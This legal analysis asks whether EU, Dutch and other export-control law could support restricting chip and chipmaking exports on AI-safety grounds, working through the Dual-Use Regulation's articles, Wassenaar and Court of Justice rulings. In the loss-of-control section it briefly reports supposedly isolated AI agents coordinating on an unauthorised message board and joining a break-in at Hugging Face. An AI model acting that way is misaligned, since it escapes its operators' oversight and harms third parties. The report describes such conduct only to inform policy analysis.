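# Can the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea Restrict Exports on AI-Safety Grounds? The Legal Authority in Each Country

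## How export-control laws grant power, and what an AI-risk ground would be

Export controls are laws that require a company to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Most of them cover weapons and dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civil and military uses. For example, a machine tool that cuts car parts can also cut missile parts. In October 2022 the United States extended its controls on advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, and Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, according to the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024). Governments have defended such rules mainly on military and national-security grounds. Artificial intelligence (AI) also poses dangers that have little to do with the military, and a government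 might one day want to restrict exports of chips or chipmaking machines because of them. Whether the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea could lawfully do so depends on the wording of each country's statutes and on how officials and judges interpret them.

Makers of advanced AI chips have few alternatives to suppliers in these three countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on a chip, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron and Screen make the tools that coat silicon wafers with a light-sensitive film, etch the printed pattern into the material beneath and clean the wafers between steps. Other Japanese firms supply much of the film and many of the wafers. South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung make most of the world's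 high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from idling.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If they did not, it would extend US controls to their products. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026, "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," as reported in Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). This dispute is about who sets Dutch export policy, and it does not settle which reasons for restricting exports Dutch law would accept.

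### From statute to licence

A minister needs a legal power to stop a shipment, and that power usually comes from a statute. Many export-control statutes open with a purpose clause, a sentence or two on what the power is for. Although the clause is worded in general terms, a court may strike down a decision that an official made for some other purpose. For the Netherlands, the main text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), known as the Dual-Use Regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Its aims appear mostly in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the first article, and include non-proliferation, regional peace and security, and respect for human rights.

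Statutes seldom describe the goods in detail. Ministers or officials do that in a list, which they can usually revise without a new statute. A list control requires a licence for every export of an item on such a list, and the entries are written like engineering specifications. One entry on the current EU list covers chips with a Total Processing Performance (a measure of peak computing power) of at least 6,000, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, amends that list through delegated acts, which are measures it adopts under powers granted by the EU's legislators, the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit. Each legislator has two months to object. The Commission used its powers under the regulation seven times between September 2021 and December 2025, according to its *Report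 from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

Lists lag behind technology, and a buyer can do harm with quite ordinary goods. Legislators therefore add a catch-all control: a licence requirement for an unlisted item, triggered by its suspected end use or end user. The official summary of the EU rules, EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, gives three main triggers:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons;
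- military use in a country under an arms embargo;
- components for military items that someone exported earlier without permission.

Usually an official writes privately to a single exporter to say that a particular sale needs a licence, as the European Commission explains. Some authorities expect exporters to apply unprompted. In the Flemish and Walloon regions of Belgium, for example, a firm needs a licence as soon as it has grounds for suspecting one of the uses in the EU catch-all, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). A catch-all can cover almost any item, but only for the end uses that legislators wrote into it. An official who feared that a civilian laboratory would lose control of its AI system could not rely on any of the three triggers above.

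A licence requirement lets officials approve or refuse an export. EU member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, about 3% of all the goods the EU sold to the rest of the world, and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). Licensing officials consider the end user, the stated end use and the risk that the buyer will pass the goods on to somebody else (diversion). Under the EU regulation they also consider foreign and security policy, including human rights. An EU general authorisation, EU001, lets exporters who meet its conditions ship most listed items without an individual licence to trusted destinations, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not South Korea.

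An exporter who fails to get a licence can usually go to court. Judges tend to defer to a government's assessment of a security danger, but they defer less on whether the statute gave the official the power to act, whether the official followed the procedure and gave reasons, and, in Europe, whether a milder measure would have been enough. A restriction based on a new kind of danger might fail because the statute does not grant the power, which will rarely happen to a restriction based on a familiar military reason.

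### The multilateral regimes and the veto

Governments copy their control lists largely from the multilateral regimes, which are non-binding groups of states that agree on common lists. The four main regimes are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group for chemical and biological items, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Wassenaar, which has 42 members, covers chips and chipmaking equipment.

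The Wassenaar Arrangement has a military purpose. In its founding text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), members undertake to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and to keep transfers from building up military capabilities that threaten regional and international security. They also promise not to direct the arrangement against any state or impede "bona fide civil transactions". In December 2001 they added a paragraph on keeping controlled goods from terrorist groups and individual terrorists. Each member puts the common control list into its own law and alone decides whether to grant a licence. The arrangement's decisions bind governments politically, according to the World Trade Organization. The founding text does not stop a member from controlling more than the list requires.

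Adding items to the Wassenaar list is difficult because members take every decision by consensus, so one government can block a new entry. Members cannot expel a government that does so repeatedly. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and that any attempt would need the vote of the state concerned. In January 2024 the Commission wrote that Russia, a member, had reportedly blocked controls on emerging technologies. Members keep their discussions confidential, and the Commission cited testimony to the US Senate rather than meeting records. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a 2025 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), more directly attributes the failure to agree several additions to a Russian veto.

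The Wassenaar Arrangement still does routine work. At one plenary it adopted new controls on technology for making metal powders used in 3D printing. At another it removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems on the ground that they no longer had military significance, which is the basis for listing an item.

Governments that wanted more controls than Russia would allow began writing national lists. Spain, the Netherlands and Lithuania each adopted one in mid-2023, and by September 2024 CSIS had counted eleven countries, nine of them European, that had imposed or announced similar controls on technologies such as quantum computing and semiconductors. EU law allows one member state to apply another's list to its own exporters, and the Commission publishes a compilation for this purpose, most recently in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation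 of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Products can still leave the EU through member states that lack the same control. In the Commission's example, a Spanish firm that cannot export a product from Spain may sell it to a customer in such a state, and that customer may then ship it out of the EU.

The Commission has since found a way to extend the common EU list without Russia's consent. It may add items that reflect the member states' international commitments, and it does not read this as requiring a formal Wassenaar decision. On 23 May 2025 the member states confirmed that they had accepted commitments on items that the regime could not agree on, and later that year the Commission created a "500 series" of EU-only entries, including quantum computers and very powerful chips. The member states confirmed further commitments on 15 April 2026. As a result, the list in force since 20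 November 2026 also covers several tools that chipmakers use alongside EUV lithography, and chips with a Total Processing Performance from 1,600 up to 6,000 that exceed a threshold for performance per unit of area and are designed for data centres.

So a government does not need the consent of every Wassenaar member to control a new item. But the EU route changed only the procedure. Wassenaar members had already proposed and discussed many of the items as dual-use goods, and the reasons for controlling them were still the regime's. A state that wanted to restrict an export because AI itself is dangerous would need a basis for that in its own law.

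### Four AI-risk grounds

An AI-risk ground for restricting an export is a reason based on dangers from AI. Four such grounds are worth distinguishing because they differ in who has to do something wrong before harm follows.

Military use means that the item would help a state's armed forces or weapons programmes through AI. For example, an army might train software to identify targets in drone footage, using processors made with imported machines. AI used this way is a military technology, which export-control law has always dealt with.

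Misuse means that private actors would use AI to cause serious harm. For example, a criminal gang might rent computing time and have a model write an attack on a hospital network, or a cult might use a model to help design a pathogen. Existing controls come close to this ground but do not quite cover it. Wassenaar's members have their paragraph on terrorists, and the Australia Group recently tightened its control on DNA synthesisers, which now covers machines that can make chains longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500. But a lithography machine is much further removed from the harm than a DNA synthesiser, because one party must make chips with it, another must fill a data centre with them and a third must train the model, and each of these may be blameless.

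Loss of control means that an AI system would act harmfully outside its operators' control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI is a well-known firm in the United States, which EU exporters can supply under a general authorisation. An official who checked the company for military ties or criminal links would have learned nothing about this danger.

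The pace ground is that the speed or scale of frontier AI development, the work on the most capable systems, would be dangerous whoever carries it out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, the news agency ANI reported that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Pace is the most awkward of the four grounds for export control. A government that acted on it consistently would have to limit sales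 to its closest allies, since much of the frontier work happens in American laboratories, and would impede the civil transactions that Wassenaar's members promised to leave alone. That promise is political and a court might give it no weight, but it shows how far this ground is from the regimes' original purpose.

### Five questions for any export-control law

Whether a statute would support one of these grounds depends on the answers to five questions.

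1. Does the purpose clause cover the ground? "International peace and security" plainly takes in military use. Whether it takes in an accident at a civilian laboratory is a matter of interpretation.
2. Does the item fall in scope? If a law covers only dual-use items, the government must be able to point to a military use for the item, even when its worry is a different one. Advanced chips and the machines that make them pass this test fairly easily.
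3. What triggers the control? It may be an entry on a list, a suspected end use, a named buyer or destination, or a letter from the ministry.
4. What may the licensing officer weigh? An item can be on the list for military reasons while the officer has no lawful reason to refuse a particular civilian buyer.
5. What would a court examine? Judges may look only for a plain error, or they may ask the government to prove the danger and to show that a narrower rule would have failed.

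A ground can pass some of these and fail others. The most likely mismatch is that a government lists a machine for export control for undisputed military reasons, and an official then tries to refuse a licence to sell it for a reason the statute does not mention.

This mismatch is easy to miss because a rule often prevents more than the harm its drafters gave as their reason. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an American rule on remote access to advanced chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit applies to chatbot start-ups as well as army contractors, so it may well reduce misuse or slow frontier development in China. But US officials justified it by threats to national security and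 foreign policy interests, so it isn't evidence that American law would support the same restriction if they had cited only AI accidents.

A government's aims can also be broader than the reason it gives. American policy now goes beyond traditional dual-use control and seeks to curb China's growth, according to *Export Controls and the Green Agenda in the European Union*, a journal article. Officials' further motives do not expand their legal power. A court would ordinarily ask whether the stated reason falls within the statute and whether the facts support it.

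Testing an AI-risk ground therefore requires a case with no military reason to refuse the export. Suppose that ASML wants to ship an EUV machine to a civilian chipmaker in the United States, whose processors will go to a commercial AI laboratory. No embargo applies, none of the customers is military, and there is no sign that anyone will divert the machine. If a Dutch minister could block that sale because frontier AI is moving too fast, and could defend the decision in court, Dutch law would support restricting exports because of the pace of AI development. Refusals to buyers with military ties, however many, would not settle the question.

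## The EU Dual-Use Regulation: which grounds its text allows

A Dutch minister who wanted to stop the sale of an EUV machine to an American chipmaker would have to start with the Dual-Use Regulation. Respectus' *EU - Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2024) gives a consolidated text with the amendments up to November 2024. The two list updates since then replaced Annex I, the common list of controlled goods, but did not change the articles. Under those articles, officials decide what to put on a list, whether an unlisted item needs a licence in a particular case, and whether to grant the licence. The grounds they may rely on differ for each of these decisions.

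### What counts as a dual-use item

Article 2 defines dual-use items as those that "can be used" for both civil and military purposes, including items that could help to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that deliver them. A product sold almost entirely to civilians still qualifies if an army could use it, even if the buyer has no military plans.

Advanced AI chips easily meet this definition. Products earlier in the supply chain have a less direct link to military use. But the EU list has included certain fluorides, hydrides and chlorides of silicon and germanium since November 2025, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), so an indirect link seems to be enough.

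Under Article 2, goods are exported when they leave the EU's customs territory, while software and technology can also be exported electronically, including by making them available online to someone outside the EU. Sending a trained AI model to a laboratory outside the EU could be an export. But the general notes in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) exclude software in the public domain from the control list, so a model that anyone may download would probably not be covered. Renting out time on processors that stay in a Dutch data centre does not fit the definition of an export well, since no chip leaves the country. This leaves a gap for a government worried about misuse, because a gang could rent computing power to write a cyberattack on a hospital without importing anything.

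### Listed items and the general authorisation

Article 3 requires a licence for the export of every item in Annex I, whoever the buyer is. This might seem to let the Dutch minister act simply by refusing ASML's application.

If the machine is on the common list and falls under the general authorisation EU001, however, ASML can ship it to the United States without applying for an individual licence. Article 12(7) allows national authorities to bar an exporter from using a general authorisation only if they reasonably suspect that the exporter cannot comply with its terms or with export-control law. The dangers of frontier AI have no bearing on ASML's ability to comply.

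The Commission can amend the authorisation. Article 17(2) empowers it to remove items or destinations, and it removed Russia in May 2022. It must consult the Dual-Use Coordination Group, a committee of national representatives, and consider commitments under the export control regimes and "relevant geopolitical developments". Under recital 23, it should also have regard to the regulation's assessment criteria. Since the Commission only has to consider these matters, it could conceivably remove EUV machines from EU001 because of an AI risk. However, "geopolitical developments" describes an invasion better than a laboratory accident, and a Dutch minister could only ask the Commission to act.

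South Korea is outside EU001, so ASML would generally need a licence from the Dutch authorities to sell there, and they could refuse it.

### Article 4: weapons, embargoes and illegally exported arms

The main control on unlisted items is the catch-all in Article 4. It applies once the authority has told an exporter that items are or may be "intended, in their entirety or in part" for one of the uses listed in the article.

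Even military AI fits awkwardly. The buyer's country must be under an arms embargo that the Council, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council has imposed. "Military end-use" then has a narrow definition, which covers:

- building the item into goods on a national military list;
- using production, test or analytical equipment, or components for it, to develop, make or maintain such goods;
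- using unfinished products in a factory that makes them.

If the army of an embargoed country bought unlisted processors and trained target-recognition software on them in its own data centre, the sale would not fall within the definition merely because the army owned the building. Officials could argue that the software is itself a military item and that the processors are equipment for developing it, but "production, test or analytical equipment" is an odd description of a data centre.

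The trigger for weapons of mass destruction is wider in that it mentions neither states nor embargoes. It applies to any use "in connection with" developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it would cover a cult that bought processors to design a pathogen with an AI model. Article 4 therefore covers part of the misuse ground, at least where officials know something about the buyer. It does not cover cyberattacks. On an ordinary reading, it also does not cover a commercial cloud company whose customers might one day ask a model for dangerous help, because nobody intends the chips for that purpose.

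Loss of control falls outside Article 4 because, by definition, nobody intends it. The pace of AI development also falls outside it, since training a more capable model is not among the uses the article lists, however fast a company does it.

An exporter who knows of a listed use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Article 4(3) lets each member state also require a licence from exporters who only have grounds for suspicion. Sixteen states had done so by May 2026, Belgium only in part, and eleven had not, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026). The eleven include the Netherlands, Germany and France. The national laws change how much an exporter must know before applying, but they cover the same uses listed in Article 4(1). A Dutch law of this kind would therefore not add runaway AI as a ground for requiring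 a licence.

Articles 6 to 8 extend controls to brokers, to goods passing through the EU and to technical assistance, and they too depend on the uses in Article 4(1). Technical assistance includes repair, maintenance and training, which a buyer of a complicated machine will need for years. Article 8 does not cover assistance in the EU001 countries, so it would not allow the Dutch government to stop ASML's engineers from servicing a machine in Arizona. For unlisted items, the Netherlands has reported only a ban on technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction.

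### Article 5: a control on a non-military harm

EU law already controls some exports because of dangers that need not involve the military. Under Article 5, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted cyber-surveillance item once the authority has told it that the item is or may be intended for use in internal repression or in serious violations of human rights or international humanitarian law. The user might be a police force reading journalists' messages, and its country need not be under an embargo.

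Article 5 therefore refutes a common argument against AI-risk controls, that dual-use law covers only weapons. The legislators accepted that a civilian product in civilian hands could do enough harm to justify stopping its export. They were also somewhat willing to regulate a technology before everyone had agreed on the details. When a member state imposes a licence requirement, the others review it within 30 working days. If all of them conclude that essentially identical transactions need a licence, the Commission publishes the item in the Official Journal. The Commission also issued guidelines for exporters in October 2024, according to its report on the legislative tracking site EU Monitor.

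But Article 5 does not cover AI chips. Article 2 defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items "specially designed" for secretly watching people through data in computer and telephone networks. Nvidia-style processors are general-purpose goods. A secret police force may well use them to search recordings, but their manufacturer did not specially design them for that. Recital 8 supports this reading, because the legislators thought that items for purely commercial applications, such as billing, marketing or network security, generally did not carry the risks of cyber-surveillance items. A complete system for tracking people's faces might qualify as a cyber-surveillance item, but the chips inside it, sold separately, would not.

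The harms Article 5 covers also don't fit most AI risks. Repression and serious violations of human rights are things people do to other people. If an AI system broke into a hospital network against its operators' wishes, the harm might be severe, but it would be hard to say the operators intended it. A government that wanted an AI equivalent of Article 5 would need EU legislators to write a new article defining the items and the harm.

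The Netherlands has not adopted the optional suspicion-based version of this control either. Ten of the 27 member states have, though Belgium again only in part. Dutch officials can still require a licence by informing the exporter, because that part of Article 5 applies directly.

### Article 9: public security and human rights

Article 9 is the most promising basis for a national control. A member state may prohibit or require a licence for the export of dual-use items not listed in Annex I, on grounds of "public security, including the prevention of acts of terrorism" or "human rights considerations". The article does not refer to the uses in Article 4 or require that anyone intend to do harm, and a government can apply the control to all buyers everywhere.

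The item must be capable of military use, because it must be a dual-use item, but the government's reason for restricting it need not be military. The text itself includes two non-military reasons, preventing terrorism, which private actors commit, and protecting human rights, which police can violate. According to Sidley's *New European Union Dual-Use Regulation Enters Into Force* (2021), the law before 2021 already allowed national controls for public security and human rights, and the revision expressly added terrorism. The text introduces terrorism with the word "including", so terrorism is one example of a public-security reason and there can be others.

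Whether the regulation allows export controls on AI-risk grounds depends mainly on the meaning of "public security", which the EU Court of Justice has interpreted in its case law. Going by the wording alone, the term clearly covers military use by a hostile state and misuse by terrorists. A criminal gang that used AI to shut down hospitals or power stations would also threaten public security, even if it were not a terrorist group.

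Loss of control is harder to bring under public security, but the text leaves room for it. The term describes what is in danger, so a power station failure threatens public security just as much when an AI system caused it without orders. Recital 10 gives this reading some support. The legislators wanted member states to be able to coordinate their responses to "new risks associated with emerging technologies", and did not limit these to military risks. But a recital does not create a power. A minister would also have to connect a machine exported from the Netherlands with an accident that might happen years later in a data centre abroad, after several other companies had made their own decisions. The wording of Article 9 does not rule out such an indirect danger, but the measure becomes harder to defend as the chain of events gets longer.

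The pace of AI development is not a separate ground for restricting exports, because pace does not itself injure public security. A minister would have to explain what harm it would cause, for example that laboratories would release systems nobody had tested properly, or that attackers would acquire new tools before defenders could adapt. These are arguments about loss of control and misuse, and pace is a reason to act on them sooner.

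Human rights might offer another route. Article 9 refers only to human rights "considerations", a looser term than the "serious violations" in Article 5, and a minister could invoke the right to life if an AI accident threatened many deaths. One problem is that this argument would cover almost any safety measure, since almost all of them protect somebody's life. The regulation's other references to human rights mostly concern repression and abuse, and an exporter would argue that the phrase has the same sense in Article 9.

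The government must notify the Commission and the other member states without delay and "indicate the precise reasons", but it does not need their approval. A minister who adopted an AI-safety control would therefore have to put the actual reason in writing. If the government gave military end use as its reason in the notification but the pace of AI development in its internal papers, an exporter might later use the discrepancy to challenge the control.

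When the law firm Hogan Lovells wrote *EU updates dual-use control list*, the Netherlands, Spain, France, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden had adopted national lists. The Commission must update its compilation of these lists whenever a state notifies a change, so exporters can use the July 2026 version to see what their own country and others control. The Dutch chipmaking rules, which also depend on Article 9, appear there as technical entries.

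Article 9 applies only to items that are not in Annex I. Once the Commission adds a chip or chipmaking tool to Annex I, governments can no longer use Article 9 to control it and must rely on their licensing decisions instead. Where EU001 applies, there may be no licensing decision to make. A member state that asks the Commission to adopt its national control for the whole EU may therefore end up with less power over exports to the United States than before.

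The EU's general law on exports, Regulation (EU) 2015/479, may also offer a way around the limit. Articles 4 and 5 of the Dual-Use Regulation each preserve national measures under Article 10 of that law, which permits export restrictions on grounds including public security, public policy and the protection of human life and health. AI safety fits the protection of human life more naturally than it fits some of the grounds in the Dual-Use Regulation. However, it is uncertain how far a state may use the general law for dual-use items, since the Dual-Use Regulation has its own list, licences and exceptions for them. A minister who relied on the general law alone would be taking a considerable legal risk.

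### When other member states join in

If the Dutch government adopted an AI-safety control under Article 9, exporters elsewhere in the EU would not automatically need a licence. Another member state could require one under Article 10 once the Commission had published the Dutch entry and that state's authority had informed the exporter that the item is or may be intended for "uses of concern" with respect to public security, including terrorism, or human rights.

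"Uses of concern" is broader than the list in Article 4. Training a frontier model might be a use of concern even if the developer hopes that nothing will go wrong. But Article 10 has a test of intended use, which Article 9 does not. A German official sending such a letter would have to consider what this buyer intended to do with the machine, whereas the original Dutch rule could cover every buyer.

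Article 11 helps with a related problem, the sale of a controlled item through another member state. The first state may require a licence for the transfer inside the EU if:

- the exporter or the authority knows that the item's final destination is outside the Union;
- the direct export would need a licence and no general or global authorisation covers it;
- nobody will process the item along the way.

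The Dutch government could use this power to stop an export that was obviously being routed through Belgium, but not to stop a sale to a Belgian firm that had not yet chosen its customer.

### Article 15: reasons for refusing a licence

When deciding on an exporter's application, member states must take into account "all relevant considerations, including" their international commitments, sanctions, national foreign and security policy, and the intended end use and risk of diversion (Article 15). Foreign and security policy includes the criteria in the EU's common rules on arms exports. Because of the word "including", officials may also consider factors that are not on this list.

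This is the broadest wording in the regulation. If a government had declared in its security strategy that uncontrolled AI was a threat to the country, a licensing officer could plausibly treat the strategy as relevant when a company applied to export a machine. Article 15 does not require the security policy to concern armed forces. The officer could also consider the end use, which for a frontier laboratory would be training a model that the government thought dangerous.

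An exporter would answer that a consideration has to be relevant to the regulation's aims of non-proliferation, peace and security, and respect for human rights. On this view, a minister could not refuse a licence merely because a civilian customer was making progress too quickly. The argument is strong against refusals based on the pace of progress. It is weaker against refusals based on loss of control, which a government can call a security threat without stretching the word very far.

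| Provision | Military use | Misuse | Loss of control | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4, unlisted items | Arms production in embargoed countries; weapons of mass destruction | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons only | No | No |
| Article 5, surveillance items | Only with repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law | Same condition | No | No |
| Article 9, national controls | Yes | Terrorism expressly; other serious crime probably | Arguable | Only through another danger |
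| Article 15, licence decisions | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Doubtful |

The upper and lower rows differ in what officials consider. Under Articles 4 and 5 they ask what somebody intends to do with the item, whereas under Articles 9 and 15 they can ask what the government fears will happen, so only Articles 9 and 15 could cover accidents.

A refusal has limited effects outside the country. The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states, and it must review the refusal within three years. Another state that receives an application for an essentially identical transaction must consult the first state, but can still grant the licence if it explains why. A Dutch refusal on AI-safety grounds would therefore not stop a German supplier from selling a similar product. Another state's objection is binding only when the goods are in that state. For example, if a Dutch exporter applies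 to send South Korea a machine that is in Germany, the German authorities have ten working days to object, and if they do, the Dutch authorities must refuse the licence.

### Article 17 and the list of 2025

Article 17(1) requires the Commission to amend the common list in Annex I "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that member states, and where applicable the EU, have accepted as members of the international regimes or by ratifying relevant treaties. The Commission's own opinion that an item is dangerous, including because of AI risks, is therefore not a sufficient basis for adding it.

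Delegated Regulation 2025/2003 shows how far the Commission was prepared to take this wording. The Commission adopted the regulation on 8 September 2025, and it came into force the day after its publication on 14 November. Its new entries for AI hardware include 3A501.a.16, which covers integrated circuits above a performance threshold, and 4A507, which covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain them. Without the second entry, an exporter might avoid the first by selling the chips inside a server.

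Other entries cover lithography, dry etching and deposition equipment for making chips, as well as EUV masks and reticles (the templates that carry a circuit pattern) and pellicles (thin protective films). The Commission also added technology for producing chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that controls the current surrounds the channel. For quantum computing, it listed the computers, related software and technology, and supporting equipment such as cryogenic cooling systems, low-noise signal amplifiers and machines that test wafers at very low temperatures.

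The Commission gave its justification in a memorandum to the adopted text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025). It relied on the commitments of 23 May 2025, which all member states had accepted "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". According to the memorandum, Article 17 covers certain commitments that states made as Wassenaar members but that are not yet on the regime's own list.

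There is a reasonable case for this interpretation. Article 17 refers to commitments that states have accepted, and its drafters could easily have written "decisions of the regimes" instead. A government can commit itself to a control without waiting for Russia to do the same. The opposing argument is that the requirement to act "as members" loses much of its meaning if EU governments can promise among themselves to adopt a control that the regime has failed to adopt, then rely on that promise as a regime commitment. If an exporter challenged one of the entries, an EU court would have to choose between these readings.

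For the 2026 list, the Commission again relied on commitments that member states had accepted "within the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*. In practice, an item now needs the consent of all 27 EU governments instead of all 42 Wassenaar members, so a single EU government could still keep it off the list.

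Adding an item this way for a purely AI-safety reason would be harder. The member states could, for example, accept a commitment to control memory for AI processors because of the danger of losing control of AI systems. But the further the reason was from Wassenaar's concern with arms and terrorism, the less convincing it would be to claim that the states had accepted the commitment as members of that arrangement. If the reason were military, this difficulty would disappear and the same chips would go on the list.

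### Would an AI treaty open this route?

The second half of Article 17(1)(a) may be more useful for AI safety. The Commission must also amend the list in line with commitments that member states have accepted "by ratification of relevant international treaties". The main example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Commission treats as one of the sources of the list. No such treaty exists for frontier AI, but the text would not prevent the Commission from using one if states concluded it.

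A treaty requiring export controls on processors above a stated performance would give the Commission an item, a threshold and an obligation to reflect in Annex I, whereas a declaration that AI should be safe would give it nothing to add. The treaty would also have to be "relevant". An exporter might argue that an AI-safety treaty is a different kind of instrument, because the surrounding words concern non-proliferation regimes and export-control arrangements, and recital 23 refers to non-proliferation agreements. That argument would be difficult to sustain if the treaty expressly required export licences. The items would still have to be dual-use items, as AI chips are.

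Such a treaty could supply the reason for refusing an export as well as the reason for listing the item, because international commitments that states have accepted by ratifying relevant treaties are the first licensing consideration in Article 15. A licensing officer would no longer need to fit an AI accident into "security policy", because the refusal would carry out a treaty obligation.

Ratification would be the slow part. Article 17 does not state whether every member state must ratify before the Commission may act. In 2025 the Commission made a point of recording that all of them had accepted the commitments, and its legal case would be much weaker for a treaty that only some had joined. Even after ratification, the general authorisation could leave exports to the United States unaffected unless the Commission also amended Annex II.

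### The evaluation of 2026

EU legislators could remove these uncertainties by amending the regulation. In June 2026 the European Commission announced an overall evaluation of it, which Article 26(4) requires the Commission to carry out between September 2026 and September 2028. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reported that the Commission opened a 12-week public consultation in July and said that changes might be necessary to address emerging security threats while reducing the administrative burden on business. The consultation closed on 15 October 2026.

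The Commission is evaluating the existing law and does not appear to have proposed a revision so far. The results may lead to legislative proposals, guidance or steps towards more uniform application, according to a Swedish legal commentary, Mondaq's *EU-kommissionen utvärderar reglerna om produkter med dubbla användningsområden* (2026). The Commission also asked whether the rules had kept pace with technological and geopolitical change, and anyone who favours an AI-risk ground could propose one in response. But it is equally interested in whether the rules have burdened legitimate trade and helped European exporters to compete, according to Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation* (2026). Exporters of chipmaking machines would have much to say about those effects.

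## What the EU Court of Justice accepts as public security

Under Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation, a member state can control exports of an unlisted item for reasons of public security. EU legislators did not define the term, so its meaning comes from the Court of Justice, which has the final say on how to interpret EU law. Export cases usually reach the Court when a national judge is unsure what an EU rule means and suspends the trial to ask. The national judge then applies the Court's answer to the facts. The three main judgments on strategic exports, from 1991 and 1995, arose in this way, and one of them was about a machine for making computer memory.

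### Why a member state needs permission

Governments have tended to treat export controls as part of foreign and defence policy, which EU countries largely run for themselves. The Council took this view when it adopted the first EU regulation on dual-use exports in December 1994. It wrote in the preamble that decisions about what the control lists cover are strategic and therefore a matter for the member states (EU Monitor, *Regulation 1994/3381*, 1994).

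Ten months later, the European Court of Justice took a different approach in *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995). The treaties give the EU exclusive competence over trade policy towards non-member countries, so member states may not make such policy themselves unless the EU specifically authorises them. The court reasoned that a measure whose effect is to prevent or restrict exports is trade policy, even if the government's aims concern security. Otherwise each government could limit the scope of the common policy by describing its own measures as foreign policy.

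On the same day, in a criminal case against the German exporter Peter Leifer, the Court added that dual-use goods remain part of trade policy despite their military potential (*Krimināllieta pret Pēteru Leiferu un citiem*, 1995, Latvian translation). A Dutch minister therefore cannot justify an export restriction by Dutch sovereignty or a Dutch statute alone. Article 9 is one of the EU's authorisations for such restrictions, and the minister's reason has to fit its terms.

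A government might still invoke Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state. Estonia's dispute with the telecoms operator Elisa raised a similar issue. Elisa complained to a court in December 2022 after the Estonian regulator refused to let it use certain network equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, according to COBALT's *Considerations for the restriction of technology on national security* (2026).

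In March 2026 Advocate General Ćapeta, who advises the judges before they rule, concluded that member states may exclude equipment because its manufacturer is a security risk, as long as the measures are proportionate, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026). Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) reports that, in her view, only the member states can judge what their security requires and how to protect it. If the judges agree, the Dutch government could decide for itself that runaway AI is a danger, but a court could still examine whether blocking a particular export was proportionate.

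### Richardt: a memory-making machine in transit

In 1985 a French company, Les Accessoires Scientifiques, agreed to deliver equipment for producing bubble memory, an early form of solid-state data storage, to a Soviet purchasing agency in Moscow. The equipment included a Veeco Microetch machine that the company had imported from the United States. Aeroflot cancelled the flight from Paris, so Air France sent the goods by lorry to the airport in Luxembourg. Luxembourg required a licence for strategic goods in transit to the Soviet Union. Its customs officers seized the machine and alleged that the company had used inaccurate declarations to hide what the machine was.

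A criminal court dismissed the charges against the company's chairman, Aimé Richardt, and four others, but confiscated the machine. An appeal court overturned the confiscation because the goods carried a transit document valid throughout the European Community, the EU's predecessor. Luxembourg's highest court asked the Court of Justice whether this document obliged Luxembourg to let the goods through.

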